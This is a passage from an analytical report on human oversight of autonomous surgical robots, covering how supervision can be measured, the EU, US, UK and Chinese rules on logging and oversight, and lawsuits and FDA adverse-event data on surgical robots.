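The reasonableness score also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Douer and Meyer assign 10 points to a correct decision, −10 to a false alarm and −20 to a miss, which gives following the alert a score of almost 0. Dividing all the points by 10 would express the same preferences but raise the score to about 0.20.

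### Telling good supervision from noise

Anyone who knows which recommendations were wrong can easily tell apart the two surgeons with a score of 0.14. The first overrides every wrong recommendation and no correct ones, whereas the second overrides 2% of each. In Morais and colleagues' experiment with gallbladder images, the surgeons rejected incorrect overlays only somewhat more often than correct ones, which is worryingly close to the second surgeon's pattern.

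In real operations, it is hard to find out which recommendations were wrong. If a surgeon rejects a cutting path, the robot never cuts along it, so nobody sees whether it would have harmed the patient. Other surgeons can review the rejected path, but they may disagree, and they may judge it differently if they know how the operation ended. Errors may also be too rare to show how reliably a surgeon catches them. A surgeon who reviews 100 plans a year from a robot that is wrong 2% of the time will see about two wrong plans. Catching both is some evidence of good oversight, but it could easily be luck.

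Planting errors in a simulator solves both problems, because researchers know which plans are wrong and can include as many of them as they like. Morais and colleagues planted their overlays in this way. A test for the milling robot could show surgeons a series of plans, some with the implant tilted by a few degrees, or hide the markers during a simulated cut.

The more errors researchers plant, the more precisely they can estimate a surgeon's detection rate. If a surgeon catches 8 out of 10, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. If she catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. At the robot's natural error rate of 2%, a test with 10 errors would take 500 decisions. Researchers can make errors more common to save time, but surgeons who keep finding them may become more suspicious than they would be in an operating theatre.

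Planting errors during real surgery would avoid this artificial suspicion, but it is hard to justify. Even if the software refused to carry out a planted plan, checking it would take the surgeon's attention away from the patient, who would have to consent to the test. A simulator test also measures a surgeon's ability only on that day, so it can't show that she was paying attention during a particular operation months later. The simulator test is stronger evidence about the robot. If 20 trained surgeons all fail to notice hidden markers in time, the maker can hardly argue that the injured patient's surgeon should have noticed them.

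An eye tracker, which records where the surgeon was looking, could provide evidence about her attention in a particular operation, as could the time she took to respond. In the mammography study, radiologists made fewer fixations on the images when the AI wrongly reported no cancer. A similar recording might show that a surgeon never looked at the leg while the markers were hidden.

Response times are easier to collect, because the robot only has to store when a plan appeared and when the surgeon approved it. If she approved a plan with three views of the bone after 0.6 seconds, she can't have checked it properly on that screen, although she might have studied it the day before. A long delay is much weaker evidence, because she may have been examining every view or talking to the anaesthetist. Gaze data is similarly limited, since a person can look straight at an error without recognising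 it. If hospitals judged surgeons by these measures, some would learn to wait 20 seconds before pressing the button. Eye tracking also produces sensitive data about staff.

An engineer can test whether the surgeon's input made any difference by removing or replacing the surgeon's command in the logged data and recalculating what the robot would have done. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) includes similar plots, which subtract a user's input from the combined command to show the robot's part. One user mostly let the robot act on its own and intervened only to steer it towards the right object. That user's average influence over the whole movement would be low, even though the corrections determined where the arm went.

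The engineer has to define what removing the surgeon's input means. Suppose the robot commands 4 millimetres per second and the system weights both commands equally. If the surgeon lets go, her command is zero and the tool moves at 2 millimetres per second. If she gives the same command as the robot, the tool moves at 4. The two definitions can give different answers about the same injury.

A replay is also exact only for the first changed command. After that, the tool would have been somewhere else, and the camera would have recorded different images. You et al. could recompute their simulated eye-surgery robot's commands exactly, but they used the stored observations. An operation that didn't happen has no stored observations, so a simulator has to generate them.

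Even a perfect replay can be misleading. In the milling case, taking the surgeon's foot off the pedal stops the cutter and prevents the injury, so her input determined the outcome. But she had no cue to lift her foot. A fairer replay would substitute an attentive surgeon's response, lifting the foot 0.7 seconds after the first visible sign of trouble. If the injury still happens, the real surgeon's inattention, if there was any, didn't cause it.

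### Turning meaningful control into requirements

Designers could avoid some of these difficulties by specifying in advance what control a robot must allow. Calvert (2025) offers a general method for this in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. It combines Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions of tracking and tracing with ideas from research on weapons, automated driving and healthcare to form nine principles. These include clear roles for human and machine, built-in redundancy, and evaluation after the system is in use as well as during design.

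The method starts by mapping everyone who can influence the system. This includes people close to its operation, such as the surgeon, and more distant people, such as the maker's engineers, those who train surgeons, and regulators. The designers ask what each person knows and can change, and how the system responds to that person's reasons. They then add the field's risks and legal duties, decide where a human has to be able to intervene, and check the result with the people affected.

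Applying this to the milling robot could well reveal that the engineer knows about the two-second delay and the surgeon doesn't. The maker could then change the software or the training. Calvert's own healthcare example is about AI that suggests diagnoses. Its requirements include stating who is ultimately responsible, having a doctor approve each diagnosis before treatment, and alerting doctors when the AI's confidence is low.

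The framework doesn't produce a test that a finished robot can pass or fail. Calvert describes it as guidance and says that research on measuring meaningful control is still under way. An earlier model by Calvert and colleagues does calculate a score for automated driving, based on how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. Calvert finds tracking harder to build into the framework than tracing, because someone has to define and validate the relevant human reasons for each system. A requirement for a doctor's approval is easy to check but too weak, because a surgeon who overrides the robot at random would meet it as well as one who catches every error.

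A real test requires numerical limits. The milling robot might be required to stop its cutter within 0.2 seconds of the camera losing the markers, which an engineer can check on a bench. Another requirement might be that at least 18 of 20 trained surgeons stop a simulated cut before it strays by a millimetre. The robot in the milling case would fail the first requirement and, if it shows no warning, probably the second. The limits would need medical justification, since a one-millimetre error may be harmless in one part of the knee but serious next to a ligament.

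## What does the law require makers and hospitals to record and disclose?

The laws on medical robots in the EU, the US, the UK and China generally set no numerical limits of this kind. They mostly require makers to build a robot that a person can oversee, and very rarely require proof that anyone oversaw it during a particular operation. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on logs and oversight, but they won't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028.

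### What the EU already requires

Until then, the main EU law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which applies to surgical robots with or without AI. Makers must address risks in a fixed order: safe design, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and training for any remaining risk. MDCG 2025-6 treats human oversight as one of these measures. It is legally non-binding guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group of the EU's member states on how the MDR and the AI Act fit together (MDCG, 2025).

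If a faster stop or an on-screen alert would reduce the risk from the milling robot's two-second delay, the maker can't, under the MDR, just tell surgeons in the manual to watch the leg. This rule partly answers Fiazza and Fiorini's complaint that makers leave decisions to surgeons who are badly placed to make them, but it only works if the notified body spots the problem.

The MDR is much less useful to an investigator. The MDCG distinguishes between tracing a device through the supply chain and tracing how it functioned. The MDR covers the first, through a unique identification number for each device. A hospital can therefore establish which robot was in the theatre, but the MDR does not expressly require the robot to store what it did there. The maker must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after selling the last unit, but those documents describe the robot's design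 rather than what it did in a particular operation.

After a serious incident, the maker generally has 15 days to report it to the authorities, or 10 if the patient died or her health unexpectedly and seriously deteriorated. The maker must also investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the robot in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This protects the robot's log, if it has one. A December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR would extend the 15-day limit to 30 days, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Proposes Much Anticipated MDR And IVDR Revision*. Hospitals that record their operating rooms often delete the video after about a month, so under the longer limit an authority might first hear of an incident around the time the video is deleted.

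EU machinery law may also require recording. A medical device that is also a machine must meet the machinery requirements where these are more specific than the MDR's. The new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires some machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to allow recording of data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. It is debatable whether this rule covers a surgical robot with a learned safety function. Even if it does, the data are only for showing authorities that the machine complies.

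### Which robots the AI Act covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. SRT-H, which learned to clip and cut from demonstrations, would clearly count as AI. The milling robot described so far and the Therac-25 probably wouldn't. This is odd from an auditing standpoint, because handwritten software can leave just as poor a record as a neural network.

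Suppose the maker adds a neural network that computes the milling robot's cutting path from the CT scan. The Act's main duties then apply if that AI is "high-risk". According to the MDCG, the AI must both be a medical device or a safety component of one, and belong to a device that needs assessment by a notified body. Devices in the MDR's class IIa or above need this assessment, so an AI-driven surgical robot would almost always qualify as high-risk. A robot that a hospital builds solely for its own use generally wouldn't, because no notified body assesses it.

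In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* narrowed the Act's definition of "safety component". Software used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone's health. A planner that could send the cutter into a ligament still counts. Automatic camera control could also count, even if its maker describes it as a convenience, because losing the view during a cut could injure the patient.

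The boundary of the AI system also matters. If the maker treats only the planner as the AI system, the duty to log might cover the path computation but leave out the pedal, the tracking camera and the cutter, even though an investigator needs records of all four.

### What the maker and the hospital would have to do

The Act calls the maker the "provider" and the hospital the "deployer". These are the main duties for the milling robot with its new planner:

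| Article | Who | Duty | Does it require proof of oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Maker | Build a system that can automatically log events throughout its lifetime | No, though the log may contain some |
| 13 | Maker | Provide instructions on the system's limits, risks and oversight measures | No |
| 14 | Maker | Enable people to understand, monitor, override and stop the system | No |
| 19 | Maker | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | No, but it preserves any proof in them |
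| 26 | Hospital | Assign competent supervisors, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Only that someone had the job |

**Logs.** Article 12 requires the log to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the maker after sale and by the hospital during use. It doesn't list any signals that a surgical robot has to store. On a narrow reading, the maker could comply by logging only each computed path, each approval and each software error. On a broader reading, the log must also show when the camera lost sight of the markers, because that may create a risk. The broader reading fits the wording better, but it still doesn't clearly cover what the screen showed or whether the surgeon was watching.

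The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The log has to include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Normally, two people have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act therefore requires a record of human oversight for these systems, but not for surgical robots.

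Article 12 doesn't mention synchronised clocks or hash chains. The Act's cybersecurity requirements may protect a log against tampering by outsiders, but not against edits by the maker itself.

The Act requires logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, though other laws may set a different period. A badly placed knee implant can take years to fail, which is a good reason to keep the log much longer. Hospitals often have to keep medical records for years, but whether the log is part of the patient's record depends on national law.

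The maker and the hospital are each required to keep logs only if they control them. If the robot uploads its log to the maker and then deletes its own copy, the hospital may have nothing to keep.

**Information.** Article 13 would require the maker to disclose known or foreseeable circumstances in which the robot may endanger someone. The two-second delay is plainly one of these. Where relevant, the instructions also have to explain how the hospital can collect, store and interpret the logs. No hospital document explained the error message that the operator in Tyler saw, and a rule like this might have prevented that.

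However, the maker owes this information to the hospital, and the MDCG stresses that a "deployer" under the Act is not the same as a "user" under the MDR, such as a surgeon. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The *Digital Omnibus* weakened a related duty. Makers and hospitals used to have to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support it, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

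### Is it enough that the surgeon can intervene?

Article 14's requirements closely match what a supervisor needs. The surgeon must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The required measures depend on the risk, the level of autonomy and the context of use.

The Act also requires the maker to enable supervisors to "remain aware" of automation bias. A training slide might be enough to comply, but awareness of a bias doesn't necessarily reduce it. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of the robot's errors that surgeons must catch.

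A notified body could still ask for evidence. The MDCG says that makers must validate high-risk AI devices for human oversight as well as accuracy. The MDR also requires makers to reduce the risk of use errors, which they typically examine by having representative users use the device. A maker could examine both oversight and use errors in a simulator test with planted errors, although this would show what surgeons can do and not what one of them did in a later operation.

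The MDCG adds that the software of a highly autonomous surgical robot should not allow human intervention in critical parts of an operation if the intervention would leave the patient at risk. This is sensible if the robot has half closed a clip on an artery, but it is hard to reconcile with the surgeon's power to override the system. The guidance leaves the maker to identify the critical parts through its risk assessment.

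Such a lockout would make the log more important. If the surgeon presses stop and the arm keeps moving, an investigator has to know whether the button failed or the software was designed to delay the stop. The robot would have to record the button press, the phase of the operation and the reason for the delay. Article 12 probably covers a delayed stop as an event relevant to risk, although no rule explicitly lists it.

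### The patient has no right to an explanation from the Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Surgical robots are high-risk through Annex I, the list of product laws that includes the MDR, so Article 86 doesn't apply to them.

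Emergency triage software may be an exception in health care, because Annex III lists it and it can also be a medical device. MDCG's guidance gives Annex I priority in such cases, but it does so in a passage about conformity assessment. The *Digital Omnibus* likewise settles only which assessment procedure the maker must follow. A patient could therefore reasonably argue that she still has a right to an explanation.

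A separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them also applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so it would not require a hospital to tell a patient that a robot will cut by itself. National rules on consent to treatment may require this. The MDR expressly requires informed consent for clinical investigations, so EU law protects a patient in a trial of a new robot more clearly than one who has the same operation after approval.

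Since 2 August 2026, makers have also had to ensure that people who interact directly with an AI system are told that it is AI, unless this is obvious. This duty covers talking care robots of any risk class. An anaesthetised patient doesn't interact with a surgical robot in this sense.

### Will medical devices stay in the AI Act?

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the MDR and taking medical devices largely out of the AI Act. The proposal would have moved the MDR from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's logging and oversight duties don't apply directly to Section B products, so product law has to incorporate similar requirements instead.

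Negotiators from Parliament and the Council chose a different solution in a separate set of amendments. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), their agreement of 7 May 2026 removed machinery from the Act's direct scope but kept medical devices in, with a narrower way to remove overlaps. *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026) reports that Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The final text, dated 8 July, moved the start of the high-risk duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late.

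Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties it will limit for which products. It may limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including the maker's duties on logging, information, oversight and retention, but only where product law protects people at least equally well.

The case for limiting Article 12 looks weak because the MDR has no general duty to log a robot's operation. The case for limiting the risk management requirements is stronger because the MDR already covers risk management in detail. Article 26 isn't among the articles the Commission could limit, so the hospital's duties would remain. If the Commission limited Article 12, a hospital could have to keep logs that the maker no longer had to produce.

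The MDR revision could still change these requirements. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants to remove duplicate requirements in the AI Act and the MDR, and to have the Commission write AI rules for medical devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. Those rules could be valuable if they required hospitals to document supervision during an operation, not only the supervisor's name.

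The full Parliament was due to vote in its session of 14–17 December. If it approves the position, it still has to negotiate with the Council, so 2 August 2028 remains the legal date.

### Robots already on the market

Article 111 largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the new duties take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For medical devices, the cut-off should be 2 August 2028.

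In 2025, MDCG read this exemption as applying to each individual robot, so every unit sold after the cut-off would have had to comply, even if the model was old. Under the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus*, however, a maker that lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before the cut-off can keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the Act's new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

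Suppose a maker sells one unit of a new robot in July 2028 and an identical one in 2033. Neither has to meet Article 12 of the EU AI Act. The exemption covers "operators", which includes hospitals, so a hospital using either robot wouldn't have to keep logs for six months under Article 26. The MDR still applies to both robots.

This gives makers a reason to launch a model just before the deadline and then leave its design alone, because a significant change to the AI system's design after that date triggers all the relevant duties, including a new conformity assessment. Replacing the neural network that plans the cut could easily count as significant. Adding a separate recorder that only copies signals might not, but a maker that is unsure may decide against it. The exemption could therefore discourage the kind of improvement that Article 12 is meant to bring about.

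The exemption is understandable because hospitals keep expensive robots for many years, and forcing makers to redesign a working machine can introduce new faults. A narrower exemption could have let old designs stay on sale while requiring makers to export whatever data the robots already store.

### What does the FDA examine?

Most surgical robots reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the FDA compares a new robot's intended use and technology with an older device's. If the technology differs, the maker has to show that the new robot is as safe and effective as the older one and doesn't raise different safety questions. The submission may include bench tests, software documentation, labelling, clinical data and tests with representative users.

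User tests can show that surgeons are able to notice a warning and stop the robot, but these tests, like the EU's assessment, take place before sale. No general US rule requires a surgical robot to keep a log that would let an investigator reconstruct an operation. The comparison with older devices doesn't ensure that a new robot keeps such a log, because it can be equivalent to an older one that kept a poor record.

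The FDA has a better opportunity to require record-keeping when it classifies a new type of device through the De Novo route. It can then set "special controls" that later devices of the same type must also meet. These could include a log of approvals, handovers and attempts to stop the robot.

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance already advises makers to design devices that detect and record security events and preserve evidence for a forensic investigation. A robot that follows this advice might record a failed login but not the moment when the surgeon lifted her foot off the pedal. The same storage and protection against tampering would work for both kinds of event.

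In *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators set out voluntary principles for informing people, including patients and clinicians, about AI devices. They define transparency as the degree to which makers clearly communicate appropriate information, including a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The principles recommend telling people about known limitations and risks when they need the information in their work. But the principles concern communication about the device, so a maker could follow them without keeping any record of an operation.

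The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is more detailed. It recommends that makers explain in their submissions and labelling that a device uses AI, what the AI does and how it fits into the clinician's work. It also suggests testing how well the clinician and the AI perform together, where relevant. The FDA issued the draft for comment only, and a final version may have since replaced it. Even a final version would contain recommendations rather than binding rules.

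Better disclosure would fix a real problem, given the three robots in Lee and colleagues' review whose FDA summaries left out their machine-learning features.

US hospitals have few comparable duties under device law. If a device may have caused a death, the hospital must report it to the FDA and the maker. It usually has to report a serious injury only to the maker. Both reports are due within ten working days, and the hospital must keep its file on the event for two years. The FDA doesn't regulate surgeons' practice or accredit their training on robots, so it has no equivalent of the AI Act's duty to assign a competent supervisor.

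### The UK and China

Great Britain still bases its device law on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the MDR. Rules in force since June 2025 require makers to monitor their devices more systematically after sale and report serious incidents. They don't require an operational log for surgical robots or proof of supervision. The UK regulator, the MHRA, has also run a programme, AI Airlock, in which it works with makers on how to test and monitor AI devices. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

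China regulates both the product and the hospital. Its device regulator's 2022 guideline on AI devices calls for a traceability analysis that connects an algorithm's requirements to its design, code and tests. This resembles the design trail the EU requires, and it can't show what happened to a particular patient.

China's health ministry has separate rules for hospitals that use surgical robots, which it classes as "AI-assisted treatment technology". The rules set conditions for the hospital and the surgeon's training, and require hospitals to obtain informed consent and to keep and report data on each case. These data are closer to a record of use than anything in the FDA's device rules, but a hospital can report that a qualified surgeon was in charge without showing how she supervised the robot.

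### What technical standards add

Laws usually leave the engineering details to standards. IEC 80601-2-77 covers robotically assisted surgical equipment and supplements the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment. It mainly covers hazards from the machine, such as unintended movement or what happens to an instrument when the power fails. A robot that passes the standard's tests may stop reliably, but the standard isn't designed to establish whether anyone tried to stop it during an operation.

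IEC TR 60601-4-1 gives guidance on medical equipment with a degree of autonomy. It is a technical report, so it contains no binding requirements. It divides a task into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and executing it, and considers how much of each the machine does. This is more useful for an investigation than a single level of autonomy:

| Function | Who performs it on the milling robot | Evidence in the log |
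|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Robot and surgeon | Tracker readings, if stored; almost nothing about the surgeon |
| Generate options | Planning software | The chosen path, and the rejected ones if stored |
| Select | Surgeon | Approval, with the time and version of the path if stored |
| Execute | Robot, while the surgeon presses the pedal | Motor positions and pedal signal, if stored |

A designer who filled in this table early would see that the surgeon's monitoring is the hardest part to prove. The technical report doesn't require anyone to provide the missing evidence.

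Standards for the AI Act could be more specific about logs. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging and ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight. Once the EU formally adopts a standard for the Act, makers who follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The *Digital Omnibus* instructs the Commission to request standards that help makers comply with the Act and product laws such as the MDR at the same time.

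The people who write these standards will therefore strongly influence what counts as an "event" under Article 12. A general standard has to work for recruitment software as well as robots, so it is unlikely to mention pedals or tracking cameras. A companion standard for surgical robots could list the signals that show who approved a plan, what the surgeon's screen displayed and when the surgeon tried to intervene. Without one, each maker will largely decide what to log, subject to the notified body's review.

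## After a patient is harmed, who can obtain the record and what has it shown?

The maker or the hospital usually holds a robot's log, so an injured patient has to get it from the party she may want to sue. In one of the best-known lawsuits over a surgical robot, the judges don't mention a log in their opinions.

### The da Vinci that stopped working

In June 2005, Roland Mracek had his cancerous prostate removed at Bryn Mawr Hospital in Pennsylvania. His surgeon planned to use a da Vinci robot to reduce the risk of erectile dysfunction. Kelly (2009), the trial judge in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, recounts that the robot began to display error messages partway through the operation. The team restarted it several times and phoned technical support, and a company representative came into the operating room to help. One arm seemed to be faulty, so they replaced it with another, but that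 worked only for a while. The surgeon then tried to use the robot just to hold the camera, but couldn't move the camera arm even by hand. He gave up on the robot at about 10:45 and finished with ordinary keyhole instruments, which were ready at around 11:30.

A week later, Mracek was back in hospital with heavy bleeding. He was left with erectile dysfunction and pain. He sued the hospital and Intuitive, the robot's maker, but later dropped the claim against the hospital.

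Mracek had no expert report on the robot. He relied on the surgeon's report of the operation and notes from his urologist, and argued that anyone could see the robot was defective because it kept showing errors and shutting down. Earlier courts had held that a jury could decide without an expert whether an unguarded blade on a chicken-cutting machine was defective, but needed one for the bumper of a bread truck. Judge Kelly considered the da Vinci more complex than the bumper and ruled for Intuitive without a trial.

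Pennsylvania's "malfunction theory" also lets a patient prove a defect indirectly, by showing that the product malfunctioned and ruling out abnormal use and other reasonable causes. Mracek appealed on this ground and lost again. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, Barry (2010) held for the appeal court that no evidence would allow a jury to infer that the malfunction had caused his injuries. The urologist had called the surgery "very successful" and gave no opinion on what caused the dysfunction.

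The surgeon's report shows that the robot failed, but not whether the cause was a factory fault, damage in an earlier operation or a setup mistake. A log of error codes might have narrowed this down. Mracek would still have needed a medical expert to establish whether the 45-minute delay injured him, since removing the prostate can cause erectile dysfunction even when the robot works perfectly.

Mealey's (2021) reports that a federal appeals court in Atlanta ruled against a patient with internal burns from da Vinci surgery because there was too little evidence that a defect had caused them.

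### Has a log ever settled who was in control?

No published case appears to have been decided on a surgical robot's log of who was in control. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 US malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021. Of these, a log would have mattered most in a case where a da Vinci's arm moved spontaneously and cut the patient's liver during a gallbladder removal. The claim alleged both a device malfunction and improper use. A record of the surgeon's hand controls and the arm's movements could have helped distinguish the two, but the parties settled for $700,000, so no court decided between them.

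The lack of such cases isn't very surprising. Most of the lawsuits concern the da Vinci, a teleoperated robot, so both sides normally accept that the surgeon was controlling it and usually argue about how well. Robots that carry out a task by themselves are rarer, but there should be more disputes about who was in control of them.

Keenan and colleagues conclude that most claims relate to human error rather than device malfunction. They rely mainly on patients' allegations, most often of negligent surgery, but allegations are weak evidence of what went wrong. A patient who has the surgeon's notes but can't see the robot's log will probably find it easier to accuse the surgeon. The allegations also often failed, with defendants winning 77.8% of the cases from 2014 to 2021.

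### Fourteen years of reports to the FDA

Far more incidents reach the FDA than reach a court. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) examined reports from 2000 to 2013 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of suspected device problems. Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25, worked on the study.

Their software selected reports by device and manufacturer name from more than 2.9 million records and removed duplicates. It then used lists of injuries, operations and malfunctions, together with rules of grammar, to extract what had happened from the written descriptions. The researchers checked the results of each step by hand. They found 10,624 events:

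| Type of event | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 8,061 | 75.9% |
| Injury | 1,391 | 13.1% |
| Death | 144 | 1.4% |
| Other or not stated | 1,028 | 9.7% |

US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in the same period. From 2007, the rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed at around 83 per 100,000 procedures. The true rate is probably higher, because many events go unreported. Malfunction reports amounted to 0.46% of procedures, whereas studies by individual hospitals found malfunctions in an average of 3%. But a report doesn't establish that the robot caused the harm.

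The researchers also read 86 death reports and 410 injury reports from 2000 to 2012 and found no cause in 27 of the death reports (31%) and 77 of the injury reports (19%), or about one in five overall. The type of surgery was missing from 46% of all 10,624 reports, though nearly all the reports missing it concerned malfunctions or "other" events.

The other four-fifths of the deaths and injuries aren't necessarily explained, because the causes are the ones the reporters gave, and makers and distributors filed about 98% of all the reports. For half of the deaths, the stated cause was the inherent risks and complications of surgery. The reports don't contain enough information to check this, though an independent investigator with the robot's data might have agreed.

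The category most relevant to control is "unintended operation", with 1,078 reports, including 52 injuries and 2 deaths. It covers movements that started without the surgeon's command or that she couldn't stop. But it also covers instruments that the robot failed to recognise or that didn't work, so the total doesn't show how often a robot moved by itself. (The study's abstract puts this category at 8.6% of reports and its results at 10.1%. The second figure is right. The first seems to be the share of these events in which the team switched to another surgical technique.)

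Even with a detailed report, an injury may not have a single explanation. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an error that the team couldn't clear. The team was poorly prepared for this, and the surgeon carried on by moving the camera by hand instead of converting to another technique. Alemzadeh and colleagues think all of this contributed to the patient's injury. They recommend better logging and reporting of incidents.

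### The 2026 reports on AI-equipped devices

A February 2026 Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), examined injuries involving devices with AI. Its main example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery. TruDi isn't a robot because it doesn't move the instruments, but a wrong position on its screen could mislead a surgeon much as a robot's faulty tracking could.

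| Allegation | What is known | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| TruDi gave surgeons wrong positions, and patients were injured | The FDA received unconfirmed reports of at least 10 injuries from late 2021 to November 2025, most of them alleging such errors | Integra LifeSciences, the current owner, says the reports show only that a TruDi was in use |
| TruDi's AI contributed to two patients' strokes | Both patients sued in Texas, and the cases were still open | Acclarent, which sold TruDi, denies this and says it was only the distributor |
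| Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology | One of the lawsuits contains this claim, which Reuters couldn't verify | Acclarent denies the allegations in the lawsuit |

The FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the company added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. The increase doesn't establish that the AI made the device less safe. Tuoi Tre News doesn't give the number of operations in either period, so surgeons may have used TruDi more after the AI was added. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

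A lawyer for one of the patients told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If so, the records are good evidence of what the surgeon believed, but not of what TruDi displayed. An investigator would need the scan loaded into TruDi, the position it calculated and the image it displayed. The same surgeon performed both operations and had been a paid consultant to Acclarent, which is another reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Reuters couldn't review his records because a court order keeps them confidential. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528*, which covers the second patient's operation in May 2023, also describes the AI's role as an allegation.

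At least 16 reports claimed that the AI in Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed only one event and that no patient was harmed. It attributed some of the other reports to problems with displaying the data, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. Medtronic may well be right, but outsiders cannot verify its account.

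### Who can be liable?

The SAGES white paper *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* divides potential liability between the developer, the hospital and the surgeon. A developer can be liable for a defective design, poor testing or a failure to warn. A hospital can be negligent if it buys an unsuitable system, skips updates or keeps using one that performs badly. A surgeon can be negligent if she follows a recommendation that a reasonably careful surgeon would have recognised as wrong. US courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool.

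Several parties can share the blame. In one case that Keenan and colleagues list, a patient died after staff missed a bowel leak following a robotic hysterectomy. The verdict assigned 40% of the fault to the surgeon, 40% to a staffing agency and 20% to the hospital. Makers can also owe duties directly to hospitals. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington State Supreme Court held that Intuitive had to warn the hospital that bought the da Vinci about its dangers, and that warning the surgeon wasn't enough.

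A surgeon may need the log as much as the patient does. In *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence*, O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues write that a human operator is responsible for a robot's actions until it switches to autonomous operation. If a court took that view, the time of the switch could decide a case. They also expect operators to defend themselves by arguing that the developer's software was inadequate, which is hard to prove without the developer's data. They want a live record of everything the robot does, for a person such as a qualified surgeon to review.

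Sometimes nobody may be liable. Suppose a neural network passes its safety assessment and works as designed but still recommends the wrong cut, and a surgeon who has no way to check the recommendation follows it. She wasn't careless, and the maker can argue that an occasional error doesn't make the product defective. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims against EU hospitals and surgeons still depend on national law.

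### Getting the record in the US

A US patient can get copies of her health records under the HIPAA privacy rule without suing. As *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* notes, HIPAA covers health providers and insurers but leaves out many technology companies. If only the manufacturer has the robot's log, the patient will probably have to sue to see it.

Once a patient has sued, she can use discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand evidence from the other. In federal courts, the evidence must be relevant and the request proportionate to the case. State courts, which hear most malpractice cases, have broadly similar rules. The patient can request the robot's log, its design documents and complaints about the same fault from other hospitals. She can also have an expert inspect the robot, question the maker's engineers under oath and, if the hospital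 isn't a defendant, subpoena its records.

These powers are broad, but a patient has to know what to ask for. Someone who requests "all records of the operation" might receive the surgeon's notes but not a file of pedal signals on the manufacturer's server. She also needs enough facts beforehand to file a credible lawsuit, and enough money to pay experts.

Federal law protects from disclosure certain information that hospitals gather for a patient safety organisation, a body that analyses errors in confidence. The law doesn't protect original medical records. A hospital could argue that it covers operating-room video recorded only to improve safety, but would find this harder to argue for a log that the robot makes in every operation.

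The data may also be lost. Anyone who can reasonably expect a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence. If a party loses electronic data because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be replaced, a federal judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side's case. But the judge can tell the jury to presume that the data were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. A robot that automatically overwrites its log after 20 hours of use can destroy evidence without anyone intending it. A patient's lawyer should therefore write to the hospital and the maker as soon as possible, naming the robot, the operation and the data they need to save.

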